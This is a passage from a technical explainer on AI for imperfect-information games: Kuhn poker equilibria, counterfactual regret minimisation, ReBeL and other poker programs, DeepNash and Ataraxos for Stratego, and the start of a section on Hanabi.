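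A factored-observation stochastic game avoids the problem by storing the observations themselves. Every player receives an observation at every step, even when another player is moving, so the model records who learned what and when.

Public information can omit some of what the players commonly know. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives an example in which the cards are dealt so that either both players hold a queen or neither does. If both hold queens, each knows the whole deal and knows that the other knows it, although no public observation revealed it. Working out such facts can require long chains of reasoning about what others know, so algorithms usually rely only on public observations.

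### How often to bluff

Most decisions in Kuhn poker are easy. A player with the king should call any bet, and a player with the jack should fold to any bet. After a check, player 2 should bet with the king, because betting can only help. With the queen, player 2 should check, because player 1 would fold a jack and call with a king. Player 1 should also check the queen at first, because checking and then calling any bet does at least as well as betting. Both lose 2 against a king. Against a jack, betting wins 1, while checking and then calling wins 1, or 2 if player 2 bluffs.

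This leaves five probabilities to find:

| Symbol | Probability that |
|---|---|
| $j_1$ | player 1 bets with the jack |
| $k_1$ | player 1 bets with the king |
| $q_1$ | player 1 calls with the queen, after checking and facing a bet |
| $j_2$ | player 2 bets with the jack after a check |
| $q_2$ | player 2 calls a bet with the queen |

Betting with the jack is a bluff, since it can win only if the other player folds a better card.

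A player will randomise between two actions only if both are worth the same. Suppose player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, while folding always loses 1. The two are equally good if

$$2j_1 - 2k_1 = -(j_1 + k_1), \quad \text{so} \quad k_1 = 3j_1.$$

Player 1 must therefore bet the king three times as often as the jack. Next, suppose player 2 holds the jack after a check. Betting wins 1 if player 1 folds a queen and loses 2 otherwise, while checking loses 1. Player 1 always checks the queen and checks the king with probability $1-k_1$, which gives

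$$(1-q_1) - 2q_1 - 2(1-k_1) = -1 - (1-k_1), \quad \text{so} \quad q_1 = \frac{1+k_1}{3} = j_1 + \frac13.$$

The same reasoning applied to player 1 determines player 2's policy. Player 1 is indifferent between betting and checking the jack if $1 - 3q_2 - 2 = -2$, and between calling and folding the queen if $2j_2 - 2 = -(j_2+1)$, so $q_2 = j_2 = 1/3$.

Player 2 thus has one equilibrium policy, while player 1 has a family of them. Player 1 can bluff with the jack at any rate $j_1$ from 0 to 1/3, as long as it bets with the king at rate $3j_1$ and calls with the queen at rate $j_1 + 1/3$.

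To find what the game is worth, add up the results of the six equally likely deals. Player 1's expected gain is

$$V = \frac16\Big[\,j_1 - q_1 + j_2(3q_1 - 1 - k_1) + q_2(k_1 - 3j_1)\Big].$$

If player 1 uses a policy from the family, the terms in both round brackets are zero, so $V = (j_1 - q_1)/6 = -1/18$ whatever $j_2$ and $q_2$ are. If player 2 uses its equilibrium policy, substituting $j_2 = q_2 = 1/3$ also gives $-1/18$, whatever $j_1$, $k_1$ and $q_1$ are. Each player can therefore guarantee this result on its own, and neither can guarantee a better one. Player 1 loses about 0.056 chips per hand because it acts first.

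This guarantee makes equilibrium a much stronger goal here than for the rescuers, who could be stuck in an equilibrium worth −314. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same value. A player who uses an equilibrium policy and plays each seat equally often cannot lose on average against any opponent.

At equilibrium, player 1 loses one chip on average with the jack whether it bets or checks, so bluffing with the jack doesn't make money directly. Bluffing does stop player 2 from safely folding every queen. Suppose player 1 always bets the king and calls with two thirds of its queens, so that the equilibrium bluffing rate is 1/3. If player 1 never bluffs, player 2 can fold every queen, and player 1's loss doubles to 1/9 of a chip per hand. If player 1 bluffs with half its jacks, player 2 can call with every queen, and the loss is again 1/9.

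### Deterministic policies lose more

A natural "honest" policy for player 1 is to bet the king, check everything else and fold the queen to a bet. An opponent who knows this will always bluff with a jack after a check and always fold a queen to a bet. Player 1 then loses 1/3 of a chip per hand on average, six times the equilibrium loss.

Other deterministic policies do better, but trying every combination of zeros and ones in the formula shows that player 1 can guarantee no better than −1/6 without randomising. Player 2 can't guarantee better than −1/6 either, although it could expect to win 1/18 by randomising. The rescuers didn't need to randomise, because nobody was trying to exploit them.

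A deterministic policy may do well for a while, because an opponent has to know or learn it before exploiting it. A poker program's score against its training partner therefore doesn't show how exploitable the program is. Researchers instead measure its exploitability, which is how much worse it does against a best response than an equilibrium strategy would.

### Why one part of the game can't be solved alone

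In chess, a position has the same value however the players reached it. A program can therefore look a few moves ahead, estimate the values of the resulting positions, and work backwards to choose a move. AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, combines this kind of search with a neural network that estimates the values.

In Kuhn poker, the same method fails when player 2 has a queen and faces a bet. If a fraction $f$ of the bets come from jacks, calling is worth $2f - 2(1-f) = 4f - 2$ and folding is worth −1, so player 2 should call if $f$ is above 1/4. But $f$ depends on how player 1 plays at two other information sets, which player 2 cannot observe. A player's own decisions also depend on each other. The right rate for player 1 to call with a queen, $q_1 = (1+k_1)/3$, depends on what it would have done with a king.

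*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a modified game of rock-paper-scissors. The winner receives 2 instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. Player 1 chooses first, but player 2 doesn't see the choice. In equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. Every choice averages 0 against this mixture. Rock, for example, loses 1 with probability 0.4 and wins 2 with probability 0.2.

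If player 1 looks one move ahead and replaces the rest of the game with its equilibrium value, rock, paper and scissors all have value 0, so every policy looks equally good. Always choosing rock looks as good as the correct mixture, although an opponent could beat it every time with paper. The three values are correct only if player 1 chooses each action at the right rate, and a search that treats them as fixed lacks the information it needs to find those rates.

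### Self-play that goes in circles

It might seem that two programs could find the equilibrium by playing each other and improving in turn. In Kuhn poker, alternating best replies can instead produce a cycle:

| Step | Who adapts | Best reply to the other's latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | bet only kings, fold queens to a bet |
| 2 | player 2 | bluff with every jack, fold queens to a bet |
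| 3 | player 1 | bluff with every jack, check kings, call with queens |
| 4 | player 2 | never bluff, call with queens |

Player 1's best reply to step 4 is the policy in step 1, so the cycle starts again. Each change improves a player's results against the current opponent, but neither player gets closer to equilibrium. Averaging the policies over the cycle doesn't solve this, because player 1's average policy bluffs with half its jacks and a best response beats it by 1/6 of a chip per hand.

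Schmid gives a similar example with two actions per player and warns that smaller learning steps don't remove the problem. Self-play can cycle even in a game with a deterministic equilibrium. Schmid adds a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors, called "water", which draws with every action. Both players choosing water is an equilibrium, but self-play can keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors.

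One remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past policies instead of just the latest policy. Mathematicians proved in 1951 that these averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but convergence can take a very large number of rounds.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker programs are based on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The regret for an action is how much more a player would have earned in total by always choosing that action than by following the policies it used. Regret matching turns these regrets into a policy. The player chooses only among actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses all actions with equal probability.

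CFR applies this rule separately at every information set. It needs a value for each action there, and this value has to allow for how likely each hidden position is. For an information set $I$ of player $i$ and an action $a$, the counterfactual value is

$$q_i(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} P_{-i}(h)\, u_i(h,a),$$

where $h$ is a position in the set and $u_i(h,a)$ is what the player can expect after taking $a$ there. $P_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to $h$ if player $i$ does everything it can to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part. Leaving out the player's own probabilities lets CFR keep learning about situations that its current policy avoids.

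In this example, player 1 holds the jack and makes the opening decision, and both players initially choose each action with probability 1/2. Player 2 holds the queen or the king, and each of the two deals has probability 1/6.

- If player 1 bets, player 2 folds half the time and calls half the time, which is worth $(1-2)/2 = -0.5$ against either card. The counterfactual value is $2 \cdot \frac16 \cdot (-0.5) \approx -0.167$.
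- If player 1 checks, half the time player 2 checks too and player 1 loses 1. Otherwise player 2 bets, and player 1 loses 1.5 on average by folding or calling at random. The counterfactual value is $2 \cdot \frac16 \cdot (-1.25) \approx -0.417$.

The average of these values under the current policy is −0.292. The regret is therefore 0.125 for betting and −0.125 for checking, so player 1 always bluffs with the jack in the next round.

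Meanwhile, CFR has updated the other information sets. Player 2 now always calls with a queen or king, so bluffing loses 2 each time and its counterfactual value drops to −0.667. After a check, player 2 now always bets and player 1 always folds the jack, so checking has a counterfactual value of −0.333. The regret for checking grows by 0.333, and the regret for betting doesn't change.

| Round | Bluffing rate | Value of betting | Value of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
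|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.167 | −0.417 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.667 | −0.333 | 0.125 | 0.208 |

In round 3, player 1 therefore bluffs with probability $0.125/(0.125+0.208) = 0.375$. This is close to the range of equilibrium rates, but CFR hasn't converged. The current policies can keep oscillating, and only their averages are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

The proof has two parts. First, a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, so it is enough to reduce the regret at each information set separately. Second, if both players' average regret is small in a two-player zero-sum game, neither can gain much by deviating from the average policies. With regret matching, the upper bound on the distance from equilibrium after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

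Garrido-Merchán ran regret matching against itself on ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The policies cycled, but after 20,000 rounds their average was (0.334, 0.329, 0.337), with an exploitability of 0.014. Keeping only the final policy from this kind of training would therefore give the wrong policy.

A straightforward version of CFR visits every position in the game on every iteration. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Game Representations* that many poker implementations avoid this by handling all the hands that fit the same public bets together. They found this much faster on part of a poker game. But the speedup depends on having plenty of public information, so they warn that CFR may perform worse than its record in poker suggests in games like blind chess, where players see little of each other's moves.

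### Searching over public beliefs

Full-size poker is far too large to solve completely. Schmid puts the version of no-limit Texas hold'em used in the annual computer poker competition at about $6 \times 10^{161}$ information states, each a possible record of what a player has observed and done. A program has to search ahead from the current situation instead, which requires a kind of position whose value is well defined.

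Brown and colleagues explain the solution with a game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards, which only a referee can see. On its turn, a player announces how likely it would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Both players hear the announcement and see the action, so both can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card in either hand.

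Nobody has private information in this new game, but it is strategically the same as the original if the players in the original know each other's policies. Each announcement is a prescription, like the rules the coordinator gave the rescuers, except that it can include random choices and the two players have opposing goals. A position in the new game is a public belief state, which consists of the public history and the probability of each player's possible private information. With 52 cards, a public belief state contains 104 probabilities, and an announcement about three actions contains 156.

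For Kuhn poker, Garrido-Merchán considers a strategy in which player 1 always checks the jack and the queen and checks the king with probability 2/3. After a check, the public belief about player 1's card is 0.375 for the jack, 0.375 for the queen and 0.25 for the king. This public belief state is valid but does not arise in equilibrium, because player 1 bets only with the king and player 2 could therefore fold every queen to a bet. In any equilibrium where player 1 sometimes bets, the belief after a bet is 1/4 for the jack and 3/4 for the king.

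In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a unique value, so a program can once again look ahead and estimate values at the end of its search. Brown and colleagues built ReBeL on this idea. It learns by playing against itself:

1. From the current public belief state, ReBeL builds the part of the game that covers the next few actions.
2. It runs CFR on that part. In every round, a neural network estimates what each possible private hand is worth in the public belief states at the end.
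3. The values that CFR finds for the starting point become training data for the network.
4. ReBeL picks one of the public belief states at the end and repeats the process from there until the hand is over.

In a game without hidden information, ReBeL works much like AlphaZero. Brown and colleagues prove that it approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if its network learns accurately enough.

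Playing against a real opponent is harder because the program doesn't know the opponent's policy. It has to assume one to calculate its beliefs, and a small error in that assumption can completely change its reply. In Kuhn poker, player 2 should fold every queen to a bet if it believes 24% of bets are bluffs, and call with every queen if it believes 26% are. The value of its position is nearly the same in both cases, but an opponent can exploit either reply.

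The same thing happens in the modified rock-paper-scissors game. Suppose player 2's search estimates player 1's policy as 0.4001 rock, 0.3999 paper and 0.2 scissors. Always choosing paper is a best reply, but an opponent who knew how the program worked could choose scissors and win 2 every time. ReBeL avoids this by stopping CFR at a random round and calculating beliefs from that round's policies. Any single reply may still be deterministic, but over many runs the replies average to approximately an equilibrium policy.

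### From three cards to full poker

Several programs used these ideas to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers usually report the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory opening bet.

DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at the two-player game, according to Schmid, one of its developers. *DeepStack* (2017) describes the study in which it played them, and the researchers published every hand. The program recalculated its policy throughout each hand, using a neural network to value public belief states beyond the limit of its search. Its developers trained the network on randomly generated situations instead of self-play, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. This worked because the developers used poker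 knowledge to choose realistic situations and simplify the inputs. When ReBeL's developers trained a network on random beliefs in a smaller version of hold'em, it learned nothing useful.

Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus beat four leading specialists in the two-player game in a 120,000-hand match, played over 20 days in January 2017. Libratus calculated a rough policy for the whole game beforehand, then worked out finer policies for later parts of a hand during play. Because no part of the game can be solved alone, it made each finer policy fit the rough policy for the rest of the game.

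Pluribus extended this approach to six players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe it as stronger than top professionals. Where its search stopped looking ahead, Pluribus assumed each player would choose among several ready-made policies for the rest of the hand, so it didn't need a network to value public belief states. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it played 13 professionals in the main experiment, five at a time. Facebook AI says Pluribus would have won about $5 per hand if each chip had been worth a dollar.

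| Program | Opponents | Hands | Thousandths of a big blind won per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | four specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 ± 39 |
| Pluribus | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 ± 25 |
| ReBeL | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 ± 69 |

The margins are one standard deviation or standard error, so the evidence for Libratus is much stronger than for the other two. Dong Kim did best of the four specialists against Libratus, losing only 29 ± 78. ReBeL's larger win against Kim doesn't clearly show that it is stronger than Libratus, since the two results differ by 136 with a margin of about 104. But ReBeL used much less poker knowledge than its predecessors and took under two seconds per hand.

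The Pluribus result also has less theory behind it. An equilibrium policy guarantees nothing against five opponents, and the proofs for CFR and ReBeL cover only two-player zero-sum games. Pluribus shows that the methods can still work well with more players, at least in poker.

These programs are several years old, but their basic methods are still in use. In November 2026, Garrido-Merchán presented CFR and public belief states as the standard tools for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The 2023 program Student of Games uses public belief states in the same way as ReBeL.

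The main limit on these methods is how much information the players keep private. In Texas hold'em, each player has at most 1,326 possible two-card hands, so a network can take a probability for each hand as input. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes infeasible in games with little common knowledge, such as Recon Chess, in which players don't see each other's moves. Stratego, with 40 hidden pieces on each side, has the same problem.

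## Stratego: when there is too much hidden information to track

Stratego is a two-player board game in which neither player sees the ranks of the other's pieces. Poker programs store a probability for each possible hand, but Stratego has far too many possible set-ups for a program to do the same. In 2025 a program beat the game's most successful human player by examining a small sample of these set-ups before each move.

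### What the players see

Each player has a Flag, six Bombs and 33 pieces that can move: a Marshal, a General, two Colonels, three Majors, four Captains, four Lieutenants, four Sergeants, five Miners, eight Scouts and a Spy. The players secretly arrange their pieces on the four rows nearest to them and then take turns moving one piece. A piece that moves onto an enemy's square fights it. Both players then see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. There are a few exceptions, such as Miners being able to remove Bombs. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

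The world state includes the position and type of every piece. A player sees all the positions and the types of its own pieces, but learns an enemy piece's type for certain only from a fight or from a move that just one type can make. After the set-up all observations are public, because both players see every move and the result of every fight. The difficulty comes from how much each player knows privately at the start. Allowing for identical pieces, the number of possible set-ups is

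$$\frac{40!}{6!\;8!\;5!\;(4!)^3\;3!\;2!} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{33}.$$

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this number with the 1,326 hands of hold'em. A public belief state would need one probability per set-up for each player. At a billion set-ups per second, a computer would need about $4.5 \times 10^{16}$ years to go through one player's list.

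The number of possible set-ups falls slowly during play. An enemy piece that moves one square can't be a Bomb or the Flag, which leaves 33 of every 40 set-ups. A piece that moves several squares at once must be a Scout, which leaves one in five. Even a fight that reveals the Marshal leaves about $3.5 \times 10^{31}$ set-ups. Late in the game, seven hidden pieces of seven different types can still be arranged in $7! = 5{,}040$ ways, almost four times the number of hold'em hands.

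In poker, the shuffled deck determines how likely each hand is at the start. In Stratego, each player arranges their own pieces, so even the initial belief about where the opponent's pieces are depends on the opponent's policy. A player who always hid the Flag in the same corner would be easy to beat, so a good policy has to randomise the set-up as well as the moves.

### DeepNash: learning without search

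Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind published DeepNash in 2022. Its neural network took in what the player could see, including recent moves, and gave a probability for each possible move. DeepNash didn't search ahead or calculate beliefs about the hidden pieces, so anything it inferred about them stayed implicit in the network.

DeepNash learned by playing against itself, which can go round in circles, as it does in Kuhn poker. Averaging the policies, as in counterfactual regret minimisation, is awkward with large neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't generally average their policies. DeepNash used regularised Nash dynamics instead, a method designed to bring the latest policy itself to an equilibrium:

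1. Each player $i$ gets a reference policy $\rho_i$ that gives every action some probability.
2. The reward changes to penalise departures from the reference policy. If the players' current policies are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and they choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, player 1 receives

$$\tilde R_1 = R_1 - \eta \log\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\rho_1(a_1)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\rho_2(a_2)}.$$

3. The players learn by self-play with this reward until their policies settle.
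4. The settled policies become the new reference policies, and the process returns to step 2.

A player now loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. The other player gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum.

Matching pennies shows why the penalty stops the cycling. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads, and let $u = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $v = \log\frac{y}{1-y}$ be the same quantities as log-odds. In a standard model of learning, called replicator dynamics, the log-odds of heads rise at a rate equal to the advantage of heads over tails. With the penalty, the rates of change are

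$$\dot u = 2(2y-1) - \eta\,(u - u_\rho), \qquad \dot v = -2(2x-1) - \eta\,(v - v_\rho),$$

where $u_\rho$ and $v_\rho$ are the log-odds in the reference policies.

Without the penalty, the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ never changes. It is largest at the equilibrium, $x = y = 0.5$, so players who start anywhere else circle that point forever. If $\eta$ is positive and the reference policies are fifty-fifty, the players spiral inward instead. Near the equilibrium, their distance from it in log-odds shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta t}$.

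A bad reference policy makes the players converge to the wrong policies, and step 4 corrects this. Suppose both reference policies show heads with probability 0.8 and $\eta = 0.5$. The last column gives the exploitability, which here is the average amount a best response would win against each player.

| Round | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial reference | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
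| 1 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance to it by $\eta/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, about 0.45 here. A smaller penalty reduces the number of rounds, but the players take longer to settle in each one. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for Stratego, so DeepNash approximated the steps with a neural network and a very large number of sampled games.

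DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it also won 42 of 50 games against people on Gravon, an online platform, where DeepMind (2022) reported an all-time top-three ranking. Sokota and colleagues are less impressed by the results against people, because most strong players had left Gravon by then. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

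### Ataraxos: sampling the hidden pieces

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, returns to using search. It uses one network to arrange its pieces, a second to choose moves and estimate who will win, and a third to predict the opponent's hidden pieces.

The first two learn together by self-play. Training also penalizes the move network for departing from a reference policy, but this reference policy never changes. It picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. Instead of changing the reference, Ataraxos reduces the penalty during training. The penalty's coefficient in round $t$ is $0.05/t^{0.3}$, which falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 rounds. The updates to the network also get smaller. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost its randomness and often became easy to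 exploit. When they reduced it too slowly, the program remained weaker than it could have been.

The belief network trains on games that the finished program plays against itself, in which the true types are known. It predicts the enemy's hidden pieces one after another. If $z_k$ is the type of the $k$-th hidden piece and $h$ is what the player has observed, the probability of a whole arrangement is

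$$P(z_1, \dots, z_n \mid h) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(z_k \mid z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}, h).$$

Predicting each piece separately can produce impossible set-ups. Suppose only a Flag and a Bomb remain hidden, and either piece is equally likely to be the Flag. Sampling the two types independently would produce two Flags or two Bombs half the time. The network can avoid this by conditioning the second type on the first. It can then produce likely set-ups more often than unlikely ones without listing $10^{33}$ probabilities.

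Before each move, Ataraxos searches as follows:

1. The belief network samples possible enemy arrangements, about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves. With 20 legal moves, that makes 50 samples.
2. The program tries each legal move against each sample, and the move network plays the next 39 moves for both sides.
3. The move network estimates the value of the resulting positions, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The average for move $a$ is $q(a)$.
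4. The program combines these values with the move network's policy $\pi_0$ and the reference policy $\rho$, and draws its move from

$$\pi(a) \propto \left[e^{q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(a)^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.002,\; \beta = 0.02.$$

Fifty samples can be useful because the error of an average depends on the number of samples and how much their values vary, not on how many possibilities exist. The samples are also the same for every move, so an unrepresentative set tends to distort the moves' values in similar ways.

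The exponent $\beta$ keeps the search close to the move network's policy. Suppose $\rho$ and $\pi_0$ both assign equal probability to two moves, and the search values the first at 0.30 and the second at 0.25. The first move then becomes $e^{0.05/0.022} \approx 9.7$ times as likely as the second. With $\beta = 0$ the factor would be $e^{25}$, and the program would almost never choose the second move.

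Sokota and colleagues tested several versions of the search using Elo ratings, on which a lead of 123 points corresponds to a score of about 67%:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| move network without search | 2095 |
| full search | 2218 |
| full search, but assuming the enemy arranges and moves pieces at random | 2148 |
| full search with $\beta = 0$ | 1733 |

Without the pull towards the move network, searching made the program play much worse than not searching. The simulations use the move network for both sides, so an unrestrained search exploits quirks of that network that real opponents don't share. The program seems to play better with learned beliefs than with random ones, but the two ratings have overlapping margins of error.

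This search takes much less computation than solving part of the game over public belief states, but it is more limited. It samples the hidden pieces that an opponent who plays like Ataraxos might have, but a human may arrange pieces quite differently. The search also imitates a single extra training step, so extra computing time can improve it only up to a point.

### Results against people

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them in later games. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

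| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Estimated training cost | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Search during play | none | 1,000 simulations per move |
| World championship demonstrations | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

Sokota and colleagues estimated both costs at 2025 prices, relying partly on a DeepNash author's memory of how long its training took. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

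The same researchers also built a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has only eight pieces. Once a side's pieces are on the board, their types can be arranged in at most $8! = 40{,}320$ ways, but no program had beaten the top players at this game either. Much of the program's strength comes from self-play, since the network won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players even without search. It beat Niemeijer by only 26 wins to 21, and adding search improved this to 31 wins to 14.

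In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, Zewe (2026) still presented Ataraxos as the game's leading program in September 2026. Related methods have worked in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, using only wins and losses as rewards. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

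### How much game theory the learning needs

The Generals.io program uses a plain policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. Researchers had long believed that such methods fail in games with hidden information unless they are combined with a procedure from game theory. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested this belief with seven algorithms:

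| Algorithm | Main idea |
|---|---|
| NFSP | fictitious play with neural networks |
| PSRO | respond to the best mixture of past policies |
| ESCHER | counterfactual regret minimisation with neural networks |
| R-NaD | the regularised dynamics behind DeepNash |
| PPO, PPG, MMD | general policy gradient methods |

The test needed games large enough to be challenging but small enough for an exact calculation of exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues used a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of noughts and crosses or 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states. If $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is player 1's expected result, the exploitability of a pair of policies is

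$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \tfrac12\Big[\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')\Big].$$

This is the same average as in the matching pennies table, and it is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

For each game and algorithm, the researchers tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. The three general policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game.

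Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are rather similar, and that other variants, other settings or longer training might change the ranking. Four of the nine authors also built Ataraxos, and Sokota had earlier helped develop MMD, so they had some stake in the outcome. But the team gave every algorithm the same number of trials and published all the runs.

PPO, PPG and MMD all protect against cycling by encouraging random play and limiting how much the policy changes at each update, so the results don't show that self-play works without such protection. The researchers encouraged random play more strongly than is usual for single-agent problems. DeepNash and Ataraxos also rely on regularisation. Computing best responses or averaging past policies seems unnecessary, at least in these games. The details of the policy gradient method may still matter. *GAE Falls Short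 in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, criticises a standard way of estimating how much better an action was than expected. Sokota and colleagues found that their set-up network learned better from the final results of games than from such estimates.

### Winning matches and being hard to exploit

Rudolph and colleagues could calculate exploitability because their largest game has only about 29 billion states. Stratego's game tree has around $10^{535}$ nodes, so an exact calculation is impossible. The evidence for DeepNash and Ataraxos is match results and ratings, which measure strength against particular opponents rather than distance from an equilibrium.

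The two can differ widely. In the first row of the matching pennies table, both players show heads with probability 0.8, and player 1 wins 0.36 per game on average. But an opponent who always showed tails would win an average of 0.6 per game against the same policy.

DeepMind wrote that DeepNash's style of play "converges to a Nash equilibrium". That describes the idealised learning method, and nobody has shown how close the trained network came to an equilibrium. Its nine losses at the 2023 world championship aren't enough to judge this by, since even an equilibrium player loses individual games.

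A match can show that a policy is exploitable if the opponent wins on average, but a win for the policy can't show that no other opponent would do better. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 against Ataraxos, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. He was free to adapt, which made the match a harder test than most, but one person can explore only a limited number of weaknesses in 20 games. A stronger test would be to train a new program solely to beat a frozen copy of Ataraxos, playing both sides equally often. If that program won on average, its average score would give a lower bound on Ataraxos's exploitability.

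## Hanabi: seeing every hand but your own

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees the other hands but not their own. Unlike poker and Stratego players, who benefit from hiding what they know, Hanabi players want to share it, but the rules let them share very little.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. With two players, each holds five cards. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

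1. Give a hint, by naming a colour or a rank in another player's hand and pointing out every card that matches. This uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens.
2. Discard a card, which recovers a token.
3. Play a card. If its stack needs that card next, the card joins the stack. If not, the team discards it and loses one of three lives.

The player draws a new card after discarding or playing one. The team also recovers a token when it completes a stack. Once the deck is empty, each player gets one last turn. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all three lives. Some researchers let a team keep its points in that case, which makes scores from different papers harder to compare.

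Hints, plays and discards are public observations, while each player's view of the other hands is private. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that the players' pooled observations reveal the whole state, so Hanabi is a Dec-MDP. This treats the order of the deck as future chance, not part of the state. The players could solve most of their problem by talking freely, but hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play.

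### What the standard observation contains

Most researchers use an open-source version of the game that Bard and colleagues released. PettingZoo, a collection of multi-agent test environments, documents a two-player observation with 658 entries, nearly all of them zeros and ones. In the standard layout, they divide up like this:

| Part | Entries | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| partner's hand | 127 | 25 possible identities for each of five cards, and whether either hand is a card short |
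| board | 76 | cards left in the deck, stacks, hint tokens, lives |
| discards | 50 | every card in the discard pile |
| last action | 55 | the latest move and its result |
| hint knowledge | 350 | for each of the ten cards in both hands, the identities that hints still allow and any colour or rank named |

The last part leaves an agent with much less to remember. It also includes negative information. If a hint identifies the first card as red, the observation records that the other four aren't red. Bard and colleagues included this because people find remembering hints an uninteresting distraction, and they offer a "minimal observation" without it for researchers who want to study memory.

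An agent without memory still sees what every hint revealed about the current cards, and it can count the discards. It doesn't see the circumstances in which older hints were given. For example, the observation might show that its second card is red, but not which cards the stacks needed when its partner gave that hint, or what else the partner could have done. Those details matter only if the agent tries to work out why its partner gave the hint.

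Standard methods seem to make little use of past observations in Hanabi. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) found that agents without memory scored almost the same as recurrent ones. They note, however, that their agents' observation included the whole discard pile, and that a different observation function might require memory.

### Reading the intent behind a hint

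Suppose Alice and Bob have just started a game. Bob's second card is his only red one, and his newest card is a white 1, which he could play immediately. Alice hints "red".

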